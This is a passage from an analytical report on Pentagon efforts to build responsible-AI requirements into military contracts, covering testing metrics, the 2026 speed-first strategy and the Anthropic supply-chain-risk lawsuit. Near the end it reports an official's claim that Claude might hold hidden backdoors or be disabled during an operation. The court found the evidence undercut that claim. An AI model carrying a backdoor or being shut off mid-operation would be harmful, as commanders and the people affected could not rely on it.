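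Tradewind might have helped here, because it let the JAIC test protocols outside a single RFP. The program survives under the name Tradewinds, and GAO describes it as an acquisition ecosystem for delivering emerging technologies across the department. But there is little sign that it produced a shared approach to AI contract terms. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed, including DoD, said they'd had to figure out on their own how to acquire AI. They wanted contract terms that an agency had already vetted. DoD did not require staff to record lessons from AI purchases, but it agreed with GAO's recommendation that it should. If the 2021 pilot produced reusable protocols, they don't seem to have reached the officials buying AI.

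### The 2022 Pathway and what remains of it

DoD's next attempt was the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which Hicks signed in June 2022. It grouped 64 lines of effort under the six tenets of the 2021 memorandum, which included acquisition and requirements, and assigned each effort to particular offices. The CDAO would provide central guidance, while the military services and other DoD components would do most of the work and find the staff and money for it. This arrangement resembles the one Patel had described in January 2021. It also made progress on contracts depend on many separate buying organizations.

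A major product of the Pathway was the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the CDAO released in November 2023. According to Executive Gov's *CDAO Introduces Toolkit for AI Ethical Compliance* (2023), it has modular assessments that a project team can use throughout a system's life, and it draws on guidelines and worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, the DoD office that buys commercial technology. The toolkit could help with Patel's interoperability problem, because a buyer and a supplier that fill in the same assessment would at least answer the same questions. But it is voluntary, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Pentagon’s CDAO Issues Toolkit on Responsible AI Best Practices*, so a supplier has to use it only if a contract requires it.

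The Pathway was still formally in force in January 2026, when GAO found that DoD guidance still assigned Responsible AI roles to the CDAO and the components. DoD had appointed Responsible AI leads in the components, one of the first efforts it completed. CDAO officials also planned to gather and share lessons from Responsible AI tools across the department. GAO found problems with collaboration and staffing, and recommended that the CDAO define roles in its forum for resolving Responsible AI issues and how often the forum should meet.

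The office has also lost some standing. Until August 2025 the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary, the official who had signed both the memorandum and the Pathway. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. DoD's leadership has meanwhile changed what it means by "Responsible AI". The section on it in the January 2026 strategy is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" (Defense One, 2026).

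By late November 2026, DoD had renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Cameron Stanley, who oversees the office, said its programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted" (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). That would include any Responsible AI work still under way. But the office's redesigned website lists only Stanley and a deputy, so companies can't use it to find out who is in charge of ethics requirements.

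## Moving fast while keeping military AI traceable and reliable

Officials who want AI in the field quickly can object that the records and tests required for ethics take time. A company that kept good notes may need only an afternoon to say where its training images came from, but collecting enough pictures to test a model in snow may mean waiting for winter. Waiting six months for a better-tested model also has a drawback, because the unit must keep relying on whatever it had before, possibly a tired analyst watching video.

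### What Patel said about speed

Patel has said only about one sentence publicly on speed. In her first interview as head of AI ethics policy, in 2020, she told FedScoop that ethics is "not meant to be an obstacle or slow things down". The reporter added, probably paraphrasing Patel, that it might seem that way if competitors and adversaries put fewer constraints on their own military AI. The reporter also described the JAIC as pulled between moving fast and testing thoroughly, but Patel did not say how much delay she would accept for a better test.

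The published descriptions of two podcast interviews with Patel from late 2020 don't attribute any remark about speed to her. The description of AI Today's *Ethics, Transparency, and AI Policy at the Department of Defense (DoD)* (2020) gives only the interview's subject. Patel also appeared on the Army podcast The Convergence, in *Bringing AI to the Joint Force* (2020), with Jane Pinelis, the JAIC's testing chief, and a third JAIC official. The show notes list three insights without naming who offered them. The one closest to the topic of speed is a warning that DoD must build resilience into its AI or risk being "vulnerable or too late", which concerns enemy attacks on AI systems.

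In January 2021 Patel said of the ethics program that the JAIC would "try things, most likely make mistakes, but learn from them". She also said the work had to start in the design phase and continue throughout a system's life. This suggests that she saw ethics as part of development rather than a separate final review that would delay it. But she was describing how DoD would learn to apply its principles, and her remark doesn't show that she would accept mistakes in fielded weapons.

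### Building checks into existing work

The JAIC proposed putting the checks where developers already worked. In the January 2021 article, it reported that it had tried its model card on Project Salus, which used AI to forecast supply shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that it wanted every project to use one. It was also developing a harms analysis and a risk assessment that teams could use throughout a product's life. It hoped to build these tools, with checkpoints for them, into the Joint Common Foundation, its shared platform for developing AI. The JAIC expected that fitting the tools into existing workflows would make teams more willing to adopt them and help Responsible AI spread faster.

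The time saving would come mostly from recording things as they happen. If the platform automatically logged which version of a data set a developer used and how the model scored, the developer would have to write only the parts that need judgment, such as what the model is for and where it shouldn't be used. Reconstructing the same record a year later could mean tracking down people who have changed jobs. A checkpoint could also stop a model from moving to the next stage until its card was complete. This would take a few hours early on and may save weeks of rework.

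It is unclear how well this worked, because the JAIC presented Salus as a test case and did not report how long the card took to fill in or whether it helped anyone catch a mistake. Forecasting supplies is also an easier trial than targeting, where more of the data is secret and errors can kill people. Even when a checkpoint confirms that a box has been filled in, a person still has to judge whether the answer is good.

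Another limitation of the approach is that checkpoints on a DoD platform apply only to models built there. If a company trains a model on its own servers, DoD gets a model card only if the contract requires one. The JAIC didn't explain how the checkpoints would apply to technology it bought.

### Turning principles into measurements

A checkpoint also needs definite criteria. In August 2020 Pinelis described this as a challenge for her testers, according to Nextgov's *JAIC to expand ethics team*. She said that ethics requirements are "very qualitative" and that the JAIC had to turn them into something objective and quantifiable "for each product".

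This is slow because "minimizing unintended bias" means different things for different systems. For a face-matching system, it could mean equal error rates across groups of people. For software that predicts aircraft repairs, it could mean missing no more failures on older planes than on new ones. Each project team has to choose its own measure and decide how large a gap to tolerate, and more computing power can't make those decisions for them.

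Once a team has chosen the measures, testing can go quickly. Pinelis described a process in which a vendor submits a model to a test harness, gets results back, fixes the model and tries again. A model that does well enough moves on to integration with other systems, operational testing and tests of how people work with it. In the wider loop, which she called "devsecethops", the JAIC collects user, security and ethical requirements at the start and feeds them back to developers.

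In practice the JAIC was some way from this. Pinelis told FedScoop that few of its programs were mature enough to have gone through every kind of test. Nand Mulchandani, by then the center's acting director, said that much AI testing was still manual and that there weren't enough tools. According to Nextgov, Pinelis expected DoD to hold off on wider uses of AI, beyond making tedious processes more efficient, until it could quantify and test its adherence to the principles.

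An invented classifier shows why the choice of measure matters. A company trains a model to recognize trucks and tests it on 10,000 images:

| Terrain | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 9,000 | 8,550 | 95% |
| Snow | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,250 | 92.5% |

The model passes if the contract requires 90% accuracy overall, but it fails on snow if the contract requires 90% in each terrain where the Army plans to use it. Snow makes up a tenth of the images but accounts for 300 of the 750 errors, and a unit operating entirely in snow would get a wrong answer on three images in ten. The 92.5% figure is correct for a set of images in which nine in ten show desert. DoD's reliable principle requires testing within defined uses, which would expose the failure if those uses included snow.

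Scoring the two terrains separately takes almost no extra time, since it only requires sorting the results. Collecting enough snow images takes longer. If the company had tested only 50 of them, with 35 correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 56% and 81%. With 1,000 images and the same share correct, the range narrows to about 67% to 73%.

The Army could field the model now for desert use only, and add snow after the company retrains it. This depends on crews keeping to the limit when the weather changes. Pinelis mentioned tools that could "remind the human" that a model isn't suited to certain inputs, which might help here. Good training-data records would help too, since a log showing very few snow scenes would have suggested the weakness before anyone ran a test.

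### Plumb and Hegseth on delay

Radha Plumb, a former head of the CDAO, and Horowitz called DoD's supposed choice between faster AI adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy" in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025). They argued that people who delay AI over concerns about military use misunderstand DoD's existing guardrails against catastrophic risks, which include human oversight and accountability.

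Both former Pentagon officials wanted DoD to move faster. They warned that China was adopting military AI at an accelerating pace, while DoD was still running experiments even where AI had proven results. Their main example was a program to help military command centers process data, in which future users worked directly with technologists. The program produced a first usable version in 18 months and was deployed globally six months later.

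This is decent evidence that a large DoD program can move quickly with guardrails in place. It is weaker evidence that the guardrails added little time, because Plumb and Horowitz did not describe the tests or say how long they took. Both writers were also defending the standing of an office that Plumb had run.

In the Department of War strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, under the heading "Speed Wins", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He called for eliminating "blockers" in areas including data sharing, security authorizations, test and evaluation, certification and contracting. A monthly Barrier Removal Board would have the power to waive any requirement that is not in statute.

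Defense One counted responsible AI among the blockers, but Hegseth's own list doesn't include it. He addressed it in a separate paragraph, which may matter more for contracts. That paragraph contains the order on "any lawful use" language and an objection to ideological "tuning" of models. He also told the CDAO to align all existing AI guidance with the memorandum. The paragraph does not mention training-data records, defined uses or testing, which are most of what the traceable and reliable principles require of a supplier. Since the AI Ethical Principles are department policy, the board could probably waive a documentation rule based only on them.

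Hegseth also wanted DoD to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. That leaves little time for testing, and each release starts a new 30-day period. A new version of a language model such as Anthropic's Claude is a newly trained model, so earlier test results may not hold. A standing set of automated tests, like the harnesses Pinelis described, could make 30 days workable for office tasks. Operational testing seems harder to fit into that time for the memorandum's more dangerous projects, one of which covers AI agents for battle management up to "kill chain execution".

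There is still a serious case for speed. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report his view that the department has long deployed too little AI. Models are improving so fast that a year of review can leave troops with a much worse tool than their opponents have. Hegseth preferred to evaluate AI through continuous experimentation in the field, with feedback from operators within days, and real use does reveal problems that laboratory tests miss.

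But field feedback covers only the conditions that operators encounter. Crews using the hypothetical classifier in the desert would accurately report that it works, and the first reports of problems in snow would come from a unit already relying on it.

### The fight over tests and cost data

Congress was considering its own changes before Hegseth issued the strategy. Lawfare's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025) objected to two parts of that year's defense policy bill. One would roll back requirements to test whether a contractor's promises are technically feasible and meet the military's needs. The other would reduce the cost data that contractors disclose.

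Some lawmakers said the changes would "improve efficiency" and "unleash innovation". The defense industry, which had long criticized the buying process as too bureaucratic, broadly supported the changes. Technology companies similarly argued that the changes would help field new capabilities faster. This is plausible particularly for smaller companies, which may not have staff to produce cost reports they would never prepare for a commercial customer.

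The cost data matters to ethics because it affects what DoD can afford to ask for. If a company quotes $2 million for training-data records and snow tests, an office that can't see the company's costs can't tell whether the price is fair, and may drop the requirement to stay within budget. The testing cuts threaten reliability more directly, because a buyer that no longer tests a supplier's claims has to trust accuracy figures like the 92.5%.

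### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the argument over speed and reliability became a lawsuit, with a supplier seeking limits on how its AI could be used. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in fall 2025 DoD wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for giving staff access to AI models, and told Anthropic to drop all usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

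Anthropic defended its limits on Claude partly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told DoD that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, the company said AI allows things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei said the limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and offered to help DoD switch to another supplier. The company also said dropping the limits would contradict its values, so better test results might not remove its objection.

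DoD argued that a private company should not decide how the military uses its tools. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors would never hold "veto power" over the department. In a 2 March memorandum, Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told DoD it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that account is right, it is a strong practical objection, because a commander under attack can't wait for a vendor to respond. Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

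On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed DoD to designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He formalized the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language, writing that "we are very close here".

In Patel's project, the JAIC's solicitations put requirements on suppliers so that DoD could trust the systems it bought. In the later dispute, Anthropic tried to put requirements on DoD, which responded with the "any lawful use" clause that would remove them. Patel came closest to this in 2021, when she said companies need assurance about how DoD will use their work, but she didn't propose giving them a veto.

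Both arrangements are hard to enforce, however. DoD would struggle to detect a supplier's breach of a general ethics clause, and Anthropic can't see how DoD uses Claude or enforce its limits by technical means. Both also concern defined uses. A model can fail at a lawful use, as the invented classifier would at finding trucks in snow. If a contract allows any lawful use, DoD can still set narrower limits for itself, but it has to find them by testing, without a contractual warning from the company that knows the model best.

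The courts have split. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it due process, and that the designation violated the statute Hegseth had invoked. The evidence also undercut Michael's technical warnings. Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a deployed model, and DoD and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it for operations. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and its record contained no explanation of why testing would miss the hidden biases Michael feared.

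On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that DoD had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. "Reliable" here means that the tool will do what a commander asks, whereas Anthropic was concerned with whether it would do the job correctly, which is also what the AI Ethical Principles address. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the statute to mean that a company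 that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits is not the sort of threat that justifies a ban, ABC News reported.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's argument that the decision leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. A win there could lift the remaining designation, but it would not oblige DoD to accept the two limits. Lin's ruling leaves the department free to buy from a company that doesn't ask for such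 limits.
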